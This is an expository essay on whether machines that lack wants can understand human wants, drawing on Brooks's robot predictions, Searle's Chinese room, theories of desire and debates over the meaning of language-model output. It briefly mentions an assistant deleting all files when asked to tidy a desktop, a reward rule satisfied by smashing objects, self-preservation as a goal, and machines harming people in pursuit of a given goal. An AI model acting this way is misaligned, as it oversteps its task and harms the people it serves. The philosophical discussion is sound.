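# Can machines that lack human intentions and desires understand what humans want?

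## What it means to understand what someone wants

Whether machines can understand what people want is a question for both philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) research. People routinely understand what others want, mostly without effort, and they have wants of their own, which machines may lack. The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that machines do not even know that people exist, and the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer program means nothing by the symbols it handles. Other writers answer that a machine can model human wants without sharing them, or that its safety depends on what it does rather than on what it understands.

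The dispute matters in practice because people increasingly tell machines what they want done and leave the method to the machine. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems. They observe that older systems matched each request to a fixed set of plans or actions, while current systems accept requests without relying on such a set.

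Suppose a woman tells a household robot to clear the table before the guests arrive. The table has plates, a vase of flowers, a laptop and a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on it. Sweeping everything onto the floor would do what she literally asked, but she does not want that, and it would never occur to her to say so. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives a similar example in which a user asks for a cleaner desktop and the assistant deletes all the files.

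### Four levels of understanding

At a minimum, the robot needs to detect the guest. It can do this with a heat sensor, or with a microphone and a program that tells speech from other noise. The robot can then stop when somebody stands in its way, even though nothing inside it represents a guest, a dinner or a wish.

Predicting what she will do takes more. If the robot has logged her movements for a year, it may predict that she will walk to the hall when the doorbell rings and carry plates from the cupboard at seven. It needs only the regularities in her movements to do this, and could forecast the tides by the same method.

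To represent her goal, the robot needs an internal state that stands for the outcome she wants (a clear table, nothing broken, before the guests arrive), separate from any record of what she usually does. If the dishwasher is full for the first time, that record won't show what to do, but a robot that represents the goal can stack the plates beside the sink.

Psychologists call the ability to attribute wants, beliefs and intentions to others a theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called it a "theory" because nobody can observe these states directly and because attributing them helps to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came from one problem, which involved a box full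 of cement blocks. They favoured the interpretation that Sarah took the person to want the bananas and to know how to get them. But they conceded that this first experiment could not exclude the possibility that she was only completing a familiar sequence, since she had solved similar problems herself. The same doubt applies to any machine that gives the right answer, because predicting from habit and predicting from a goal often give the same result.

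A theory of mind can also be partial. Premack and Woodruff described one that covers purposes but not what the other party knows or believes. Suppose the guests have sent word that they will come at seven, and the woman still expects them at eight. A robot that tracks only her aim, and not her belief, has no reason to tell her.

She also has reasons for her goal. She may need room to serve dinner, so the flowers can go on the windowsill and the rest anywhere. Or the mess may embarrass her, so the flowers should stay, and piling the clutter on the sideboard would defeat the purpose. In *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, Lenman (2005) distinguishes knowing what someone wants from seeing why anybody would want it. The saucer of mud comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it makes no sense to say one merely wants such a thing without finding it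 desirable in some respect. Lenman replies that when a person wants someone to bring a saucer of mud and place it in their hands, what they want is perfectly clear, and that they seem weird because it is so clear. If Lenman is right, a robot could fetch the mud without understanding why anyone would want it.

But even the plain content of a want depends on background knowledge. In Lenman's example, "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank when the speaker is holding a rod. Listeners fill in the rest from what people ordinarily want. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says they should do the same. It distinguishes the outcome a person is asking for now, the deeper aim behind it, and the standards the person would probably not think to mention. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants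 the whole program to work and to stay in the same programming language.

A person's wants are sometimes less complete than a listener might assume. Ram and colleagues describe three sorts of gap in what a user conveys. The woman may not care which cupboard the plates go into, so any sensible choice will do. She may care very much that the jigsaw stays in one piece but not have said so. Or she may be undecided about candles until she sees the table. In that last case, she has no settled preference for the robot to represent, and better inference would not produce one, though showing her the table with and without candles might.

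### Intention, intentionality and desire

An intention is a commitment to do something. The woman may want both to see her friends and to go to bed early. Once she decides on the dinner, she intends to give it, even if she still wants to go to bed early. The philosopher Michael Bratman brought attention to this element of commitment, which makes an intention more than the strongest desire (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). Malle and Knobe's *Desire and Intention* (2001) places desires at the start of deliberation, where a person weighs them against each other, and the intention at the end, just before the action.

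A robot that ignores the difference between a desire and an intention will make mistakes. When the woman says "Candles would be nice," she expresses a desire that she may drop a minute later, while her request to clear the table is part of a settled plan. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from commitments. They also draw on a formal account by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which an agent keeps an intention until it believes the goal has been achieved, can't be achieved or is no longer relevant. If the guests cancel at five, there is no longer a reason to clear the table, even though the woman hasn't withdrawn her request. What she intends may also differ from the literal meaning of her request, which a robot could satisfy by putting the plates on the floor.

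Intentionality is the philosophers' term for a state's being about something, and it is different from intention despite the similar spelling. Her belief that the guests like lilies has intentionality because it is about the guests and lilies, but it doesn't commit her to doing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, words and pictures also have content when people use them to convey what is in their minds. A shopping list is about milk in this way. Part of the debate over machines is whether a state inside a robot could be about the woman in the way her own thoughts are about her guests, or only in the way the list is about milk, which depends on people reading it that way.

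In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She tends to make herself some, the thought of tea pleases her and the lack of it does not, and her mind keeps returning to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. The most widely held theory picks the first: to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that such an account identifies desire by the role it plays together with belief, not by any particular feeling. Without the reference to belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, and a door on a spring would count as wanting to be shut.

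A rival theory ties desire to feeling. On this view, to want tea is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has tea, and displeasure when it seems that one has none. Galen Strawson defends a theory of this kind, partly because he holds that desiring or believing anything requires consciousness. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, treats felt desires and goal states as quite distinct, where others see a single state. The choice of theory makes a large difference to whether a machine can want anything. Suppose a robot calculates one route after another to a clear table, and its map of the room counts as a set of beliefs. There is at least a case that it wants a clear table if desire is a matter of role, but none if desire has to be felt, unless the robot can feel. People who agree on every fact about how a robot works can therefore still disagree about whether it wants anything,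 because they hold different theories of desire.

### Reward functions and language models

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and engineers train or program a system to get a high total. If a robot clearing a table earned one point for each object it removed, it would get the same twelve points for putting twelve objects in the cupboard as for leaving them in pieces on the floor. The score depends on the rule as written, which can fall well short of what its author wanted.

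One theory of desire bears on whether a system that learns from such numbers wants the outcomes that earn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes Timothy Schroeder's view, based on research on the brain's dopamine system, that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A creature that could neither move nor feel might then have desires, which is likely to seem outlandish, according to the entry. Schroeder's evidence comes from brains, and his theory has few defenders compared with the one based on action.

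A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives the example of "I want a scoop of", for which a likely continuation is "ice cream". Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. OpenAI, for example, trains its models on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant.

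People write a great deal about what they want and what things are for, so a language model's training text contains plenty of evidence about human wants. Kennington thinks a language model can most likely learn what is meaningful to people, as long as somebody has written it down in that text. Kennington considers it an open question whether a chair or a glass of water is meaningful to the model itself.

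### Four questions

Arguments about machines and human wants tend to run several disagreements together. Four questions pull them apart, and they apply as well to a vacuum cleaner as to a chatbot:

1. Does the system represent people as wanting things?
2. Does it have wants of its own?
3. Does the first require the second?
4. Does safe action require either?

Detecting and predicting goals is not enough to answer yes to question 1; the system must represent a goal as somebody's goal. The answer to question 2 depends on which theory of desire one holds, and companies that build language models disagree about what to aim for. OpenAI forbids its models any goals beyond those that follow from their instructions, and explicitly rules out self-preservation as a goal. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful because Claude cares about the people it deals with. Both companies admit that their models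 may not turn out as described, so these descriptions are evidence of what the designers hope for, but only weak evidence of what the models are like.

The answer to Question 3 depends on how one mind works out what another wants. The woman's neighbour might ask himself what he would want if he had guests coming, which seems to require wants of his own. Or he might reason from what he knows about her, as a doctor does with a patient whose craving the doctor has never felt. Premack and Woodruff suggested that these methods can be told apart because an observer who relies on empathy, the first method, will make the same choice whoever the other person is. But even the doctor has had other cravings, so evidence that people can understand a particular want they do not share doesn't show whether something that had never wanted anything could understand wants at all.

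In question 4, safe action means action that does not harm people. OpenAI's document lists three ways an assistant might do harm. It may pursue the wrong objective, for instance because it misunderstood the task. It may understand the task but make a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Or it may understand the task and obey someone who wants to hurt somebody. Better understanding would help when the assistant misunderstands the task, but it would do little about the other dangers. The document also recommends caution when the assistant is unsure what the user wants. For example, if it does not know which old emails a user still needs, it can archive them instead of deleting them.

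The answers to these questions can differ, even in everyday cases. A guard rail on a mountain road keeps drivers from going over the edge. It cannot detect a driver or represent one as wanting to get home, and it wants nothing, although the engineers who put it there had drivers and their purposes in mind. A swindler may understand a widow's loneliness and her hopes for her grandchildren better than her family does, and use that understanding to empty her bank account. He has many wants of his own. A kindly uncle who hears the request about the table and tips the jigsaw back into its box wants the evening to go well for the person who asked, but he has misread what she wants.

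Question 3 is harder to illustrate, because the example must represent wants without having any. One possible example is a card in a hotel's files that reads "Room 12, no feather pillows." It records what a guest wants, and nobody thinks the card itself wants anything. A sceptic will answer that the card represents the guest's want only to the clerk who reads it, and the clerk has wants. If a program reads the file and orders the right pillow without a clerk, one side will say that the program now does the clerk's part. The other will say that the program is just a more complex record, which still represents the want only to a person who interprets it.

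## The robot vacuum cleaner that does not know people exist

Unlike the hotel's card, which holds a fact about a guest but cannot act on it, a robot vacuum cleaner works in somebody's home every week without holding any facts about the people there. Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the best-known robot vacuum, the Roomba. He made the Roomba his main example in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay carried by the website Robohub that November. Prominent people from outside the field had been warning in the press that AI might turn against humanity. Brooks told his readers to relax, and described what existing robots could and could not tell about the people around them.

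### The Roomba and Baxter

A Roomba starts up on a schedule and finds its way around even if somebody has moved the furniture. It senses obstacles before it touches them, slows down and heads away. Its triply redundant drop detection keeps it from falling down the stairs. Acoustic sensors in the suction system detect dirt by the sound of particles hitting each other and the walls in the airflow. The robot then stops exploring and circles over the spot until the noise falls below a set threshold. Brooks calls this a "rudimentary understanding of dirt". He thought the Roomba might have more volition and intention than any other robot then in use, because most of the others repeated a fixed routine or had a human operator to decide their next move.

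When a person or a chair is in a Roomba's way, the robot detects something ahead and turns away. Nothing inside it differs between the two cases, so it falls short of even the lowest level of understanding. Brooks notes that dogs and even sheep do better because they treat humans as a special category and have expectations about them.

The Roomba also cannot know that its job is to clean someone's house, because it has no internal state that represents a house, an owner, or the owner's connection to the dirt. Only the engineers who designed the robot and the people who bought it have that purpose in mind. If a necklace breaks on the carpet, the beads will rattle in the airflow much as grit does, and the robot may well circle until it has picked them all up.

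The Roomba also seems unlikely to have wants of its own. It circles in response to a noise, with no apparent belief about what the circling will achieve. In that respect it is more like the door on a spring than like Nora wanting her tea. Even so, people can safely share a house with a Roomba because it is small and slow and avoids everything, including them.

Baxter, a factory robot from Brooks's next company, Rethink Robotics, was by Brooks's account a little less intentional than the Roomba but more aware of people. A worker trains it to repeat a task. If it drops a part it is carrying to a box, it abandons the motion. It knows what forces to expect on its arms, and when it bumps into a person it stops and backs off. But it does not connect the person in its way with the person who trains it. The two fall into different categories in what Brooks calls its "very limited ontology", the set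 of kinds of things it can represent. Suppose the trainer notices that Baxter is packing cracked parts and puts out an arm to stop it. A human colleague would wonder what the trainer wanted, but Baxter would register a collision, back off and presumably go on packing once the arm had gone.

### From classifying to wanting

Brooks's general argument is about deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large sets of examples and was then progressing rapidly. A machine trained this way can tell whether a picture shows a cat, or predict from a temperature sensor that part of a jet engine is about to fail. In Brooks's view, it learns a category that correlates with cats, which is much less than a concept of a cat. It does not know what sets cats apart from dogs, or that cats and dogs resemble each other far more than either resembles a salamander. It also can't explain how it knows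 what it knows, when that knowledge applies, or what would follow if it were false.

Brooks gave a fuller example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). A program correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that could also point to the baby, and would recognise a jumble of eyes and feet as a grotesque collage. The program might label the collage a baby, and it would not help a robot position the baby's bottle. Brooks thinks that when people see a machine perform one task well, they assume it has the general competence of a human who can do that task.

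The machine also lacks wants, and a more accurate classifier would not supply them, because a classifier only produces labels. Brooks did not expect faster computers to make up for this. He compared the problem with flight. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time, and that took new mathematical work on stalling as well as computing power. Brooks was also not hopeful about writing common sense down by hand. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years collecting millions of logical sentences about the world, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it. Brooks wrote that no one was really trying to connect something like Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to a Roomba.

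A machine that set out to harm people would need an intent to do something and an understanding of human goals and motives, both of which machines lack. To succeed, it would also need great dexterity and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks thought this would most likely take centuries. He wrote that if we were "spectacularly lucky", there would be AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years (by 2044), and robots using it probably would not be aware of people in any serious way. By "intentionality" he seems to mean having purposes of one's own, not the philosophical sense of thoughts being about something.

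The problem Brooks (2017) described is very hard, but he wrote that artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think and act across all domains, is of course possible in principle. He added that he would never have gone into the field if he had thought otherwise.

### The prediction for 2050

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. One entry was a robot with "any real idea about its own existence, or the existence of humans", in the way a six-year-old understands humans. He marked it "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, when he would be 95. He did not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

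The two entries set different kinds of standard. Observers could decide whether a robot seems like a dog, and one reader of the list objected that the word "seems" would let developers take short cuts. The other entry requires a real idea of human existence, not just the appearance of one, and Brooks gave no test for it.

Brooks left the entry unchanged in both of his 2026 reviews. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* repeats it without comment, and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, lists it among seven predictions about robotics and AI that remain open. In the later review, he writes that nobody has yet demonstrated a robot that can get around an ordinary home, with its steps and clutter. He adds that he speaks with some conviction about homes because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into them.

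In the January scorecard, Brooks also argues that language models have learned which word is likely to come next but not facts about the world, so they produce something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is one. ChatGPT once gave him detailed programming instructions that relied on functions that did not exist. He says later coding assistants have made real progress, which he attributes to the mechanisms that constrain the models.

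In 2018 he also predicted a conversational agent that would keep track of long-term context and avoid repetitive patterns, with products by 2025. He judged that ChatGPT avoided the repetition but had no lasting memory beyond the text of the current exchange, and he now calls the prediction too optimistic. He wrote that work on memory still had some way to go to produce an agent that "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), he had suggested that human language leads people to overrate these systems.

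Brooks also returns to a distinction he has drawn since 1991, between being situated and being embodied. A robot is situated if the here and now of the world directly influences its behaviour, without abstract descriptions in between. It is embodied if it has a body and its actions immediately affect what it senses. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied but not situated. A robot face that converses with a person and responds to how they talk and move is situated but hardly embodied. The warehouse robots made by his present company, Robust.AI, are both, because they steer around moving people and anyone can guide them with a light touch on the handle.

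By these definitions a Roomba is both situated and embodied, but it cannot tell a dinner guest from the furniture, so having a body in the world is not enough to give a machine an idea of people. A chatbot that only exchanges text seems to be neither situated nor embodied, yet it can discuss what the guest might want. Brooks's own point is about physical work, such as helping an elderly person out of bed. A robot doing this has to follow what is going on and control the forces between its body and the person's at the same time, and he thinks current training methods neglect the forces.

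### How much of the argument survives

There is little reason to doubt Brooks's description of the machines of 2014, since he was iRobot's chief technology officer until 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), and Baxter was his own company's product. But people are now doing what he said no one was really trying to do. Geekweek's *Roboty zyskują intuicję dzięki AI. Nie trzeba im już wszystkiego tłumaczyć*, a Polish news report from November 2026, describes FLEX, a system built by engineers at MIT and New York University to help robots interpret spoken requests. When a user asks the robot to be careful around a laptop, FLEX adds the laptop to a list of things to avoid. A language model then works out what the listed objects have in common and adds similar ones. In tests the robot also steered around a smartphone,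 which the user had not mentioned. This went beyond the literal request and came closer to what the user wanted, but the system may only have grouped similar objects, without representing anyone as worried about broken electronics.

The claim about concepts now looks weaker. A language model can explain that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and discuss what would follow if some belief about cats were false. Brooks can answer that this is performance without competence. For the image labeller, he could name abilities it lacked, such as locating the baby and spotting the collage. He has not done the same for a machine's idea of people, so it is hard to know what would change his mind.

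A chatbot cannot refute a prediction about robots, but it could undermine one of the reasons for the prediction, which is that in 2014 there was no broad, usable knowledge of people to put into a robot. If language models have such knowledge, much of the remaining work lies in connecting it to sensors and motors, which has not happened automatically. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the high-level reasoning that a robot needs in the physical world. The best models scored 40%, against an average of 95% for humans, and social understanding was among their weakest points. Clumsy movement cannot explain the gap, because the test left out the separate model that controls a robot's movements. Extra training for embodied reasoning did not narrow it. The test used the models of October 2025, so the result is better evidence that a model can be fluent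 without having practical sense than that this will remain true until 2050.

Brooks is right that a machine does not want anything merely because it can classify things. But we can infer little from this about systems that learn from rewards. Whether they want anything depends on one's theory of desire, and he doesn't offer one. Harming people on purpose also requires intent and some grasp of what they care about, almost by definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* that a machine could be dangerous without any malice.

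In his 2017 essay, Brooks denied that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had given it and still not understand the trouble it was causing them. Even if he is right, understanding the trouble would not be enough to make the program stop, just as a swindler can understand a widow and still keep her money. Brooks treats intent and understanding as two separate things that a malevolent machine would need, and he does not argue that a machine must have wants to understand ours.

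Brooks's dates are the most doubtful part of his argument. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters strongly tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' predictions did not differ from those of non-experts. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing. In a comment that MIRI quotes, Sotala replied that it was curious to say this and then confidently declare that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. In his view, the study suggests that it might come soon or a long time from now, and that nobody should be very confident either way. MIRI added that someone in 1850 who knew of all the failed flying machines had grounds to doubt that one would fly within sixty years, but no good grounds to say that flight was centuries away.

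Brooks has some evidence for long delays. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argues that new research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. He says the research behind today's language models took sixty years. This history gives some support to his forecast for 2050, especially as no robot has yet come close to a six-year-old's understanding of people. It gives much less support to a wait of centuries, since even another sixty years from 2014 would end in 2074. Brooks says in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert does. In his 2018 list, he put progress towards human-level intelligence and physical skill at less than 1%, and admitted that he had made the figure up. More recently, in *Does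 until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026), he credits machine learning with "tremendous success after success" and says that nobody knows how far the current methods can go or when they will stop producing progress. This is much closer to Sotala's position than to Brooks's confidence in 2014.

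## Searle's Chinese room and the claim that programs without wants understand nothing

Brooks's doubts concern what machines have managed so far, so a good enough robot would remove his doubts. John Searle thought no performance could show that a machine understands. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he supposed that a program could answer questions in Chinese as well as any native speaker, and argued that a computer running it would still understand nothing.

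### The man in the room

Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this infer that he did not eat the hamburger. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they held a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that a program like this literally understands the story. Searle objected to this claim, but not to weak AI, which uses programs as tools for studying the mind.

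Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he returns answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories, while he does not even know that the Chinese ones are about a restaurant. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand the Chinese stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

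He later set out the reasoning as a short proof, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives in full. In plainer words, its premises are:

1. Programs are purely formal. Their rules apply to symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them contents.

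It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The room is there to support the third premise.

Searle regarded people as machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial brain could think too if it had the same causal powers as a real one. He denied only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet.

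Searle counts desires and intentions, along with beliefs, as states that are about something. He thinks a program has neither wants nor understanding for the same reason, because none of its states is about anything. So he does not hold that machines fail to understand us because they want nothing, which is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

### The whole system, or a robot

Many critics agree that the man understands no Chinese but think that the system as a whole does. According to this "systems reply", the man is like the processor in a computer, only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

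Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle adds that if an input, an output and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

The first of these answers relies on the assumption that if a man does not understand something, nothing inside him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports several objections to this. Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would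 not describe Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and personality would play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, and his failure to understand it does not show that they fail to.

Cole's argument shows that a second mind could be present without Searle noticing it, but not that there is one. To show that, a defender of the systems reply must assume that the right program is enough to create an understanding mind. Searle disputes this assumption, and he is right that relying on it begs the question. But he relies heavily on how absurd the alternative seems, and intuition may be a poor guide here. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light, and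 a man leafing through a rule book may be just as misleading a model of a fast computer.

Defenders of the "robot reply" concede to Searle that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, since people usually learn this by seeing, making or eating one. But they argue that a computer in a robot body, with cameras and arms, could connect its symbols to hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He also observes that his critics have given up the idea that thinking is only handling symbols.

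Jerry Fodor accepted the last point but thought the rest of the answer failed. He argued that Searle had shown only that one odd causal link, through a little man with a rule book, does not give symbols a meaning, not that no causal link could. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links would work. Searle assumes that a symbol means nothing to the robot unless something inside it knows what the symbol stands for, while Fodor assumes that a state can be about hamburgers because of how it is related to hamburgers, with nobody inside to interpret it. A body alone is certainly not enough, as the Roomba shows.

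### Understanding as caring

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, thought AI researchers had overlooked human needs and the human body. One of his arguments concerns how a program selects relevant knowledge. Suppose a program stores everyday knowledge in "frames", each holding the typical facts about one kind of situation, such as a meal in a restaurant. To choose the right frame, it must first recognise which situation it is in. Dreyfus argued that it would need another frame to do this, then another to select that one, and so on without end.

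People escape the regress because they are already in a situation. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus describes the things people need as spread around them where they need them, not indexed in a filing cabinet. A tired traveller knows the bar under her window is relevant because it is keeping her awake, and she doesn't have to search through her knowledge of hotels to work that out. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus raises the possibility that detached, logical thought derives from and depends on this more involved kind. In his day, computers were very good at logic but struggled with ordinary language and with recognising patterns, which animals do well.

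This evidence is weaker now, because programs without bodies recognise images and hold conversations. Language models are also trained to respond to all of their input text at once instead of looking up frames, so the regress does not arise in the form Dreyfus described. He has a better case about practical sense, as language models' poor scores on the household reasoning in Butter-Bench suggest.

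The philosopher John Haugeland put the complaint more bluntly when he said that computers don't give a damn. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains his reasoning. A computer has no sense of self, so no experience can diminish or enlarge it. But some of what people say makes sense only to someone who could feel guilt, shame or embarrassment. For example, someone translating an embarrassing story into German has to grasp what is embarrassing about it.

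Other writers hold that all understanding requires caring. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), which applies Haugeland's ideas to language models, treats care and the capacity to take responsibility as conditions for understanding. The essay *Do AI Agents Have Minds?* (November 2026) holds that a real agent has goals because it cares about things. If so, a program that books hotels has been given a task but has no goal of its own.

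Haugeland's examples support a more modest conclusion. It is plausible that someone who had never felt embarrassment would miss something in the story, but much less plausible that they would fail to understand "Could I have the bill?" A language model can also translate the story and explain why it is embarrassing. Haugeland could reply that the model draws on the words of people who do feel embarrassment, but that concerns where its ability came from and does not show that the ability falls short. (Whether people themselves need a desire in order to understand it in others is partly a matter for experiment.)

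"Caring" is also ambiguous. If it means having feelings, a machine without feelings cannot care. But it could mean noticing whatever affects a thing, persisting when that thing is in trouble and giving up other things for its sake, all of which a machine might do. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023), guided by Haugeland, suggests that with enough time people might make computers give a damn.

### Are a language model's words meaningless?

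The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a conclusion close to Searle's in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, even though it would obviously be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. So her intention must help determine what "bat" means. The same goes for "Malik is quite tall", which is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age.

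Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word. The same sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker must determine which conventions apply. The speaker does not need to put the intention into words, or even to have the concept of meaning. It is enough that Sita says "bat" because she is thinking of a flying mammal.

Their case for the second premise rests on how language models work. A model first breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. Training then adjusts the model to predict the next token. They argue that if the model has any intentions, it intends to predict tokens. They also see no way for it to know whether it is processing text, proteins or brain scans, since engineers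 can train the same kind of network on any of these.

The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing a passage. The model then repeatedly revises each token's vector using the surrounding text, so "bat" ends up with one vector in a passage about caves and another in a passage about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that any set of vectors is open to countless interpretations, but the same is true of the pattern of firing in Sita's brain. They avoid the problem in her case by assuming that she has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and they do not explain what gives those concepts their content.

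Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think a model's words can have meaning because of where the model got them. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so she has said something false about Peano. She can refer to Peano, though she knows nothing true about him, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models acquire words in the same way.

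Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires intending to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen had foreseen this reply. They think the required intention would have to be very slight, and they know of no clear argument that a model could not have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to speak like everyone else would not settle which kind of bat a speaker means. They add that even Lucy's unspoken deference depends on a concept of Peano, which they think a model cannot have.

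Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain what a machine's names refer to without appealing to intentions. They warn against assuming that theories of meaning devised for humans also apply to machines. On their account, a name a system uses can refer to the main causal source of the information associated with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has no such information, since its vectors encode facts about tokens, not people. They also point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what the model learned about the name, the account implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score refers to the boxer.

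The boxer example is a problem for the theory as stated, because the theory considers only training and ignores the customer's file. Cappelen and Dever could repair it by counting the file as a source too. The objection about information is less convincing. A model can output Peano's nationality and profession, but the dispute is about whether it therefore has information about Peano or only about the word "Peano".

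Galen Strawson rejects the first premise. In *Language without communication intention* (2018), he argues that a language could flourish in a community where nobody had any intention to communicate. His argument gives only limited help to defenders of machine understanding, because he agrees that explaining linguistic meaning requires psychological notions of some kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots are useful. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it as English, in effect pretending that an English speaker had written it. They call this "ersatz" meaning, and think people can gain knowledge by reading a model's outputs in the same way. On their account, a traveller could use a chatbot's text to find a good hotel even though the text is meaningless.

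### Beliefs and desires defined by what they do

The computer scientist John McCarthy said that a thermostat has beliefs, and Searle thought this absurd. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" offers a way to decide such cases. We treat a system as a rational agent and predict what it will do by working out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. If these predictions are reliably right across many situations, then in Dennett's view the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. Simple devices do not qualify, because we can explain them just as well by their physics or their design.

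People do see minds too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that viewers of a film of moving triangles and circles described it as pursuit and escape, and that users credited the early chatbot ELIZA with empathy. They warn that better performance could strengthen this tendency without justifying it. But Dennett's test is whether attributing a mind to a machine successfully predicts what it does, not whether the machine seems to have one, and attributing empathy to ELIZA predicts very little.

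Even so, as List (2025) acknowledges in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Dennett makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. List's test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as acting on beliefs and desires, and he applies it to both people and machines. Human beings consist of cells that have no minds, so he thinks mechanical parts do not rule out agency in a machine. He does not claim that today's systems pass the test.

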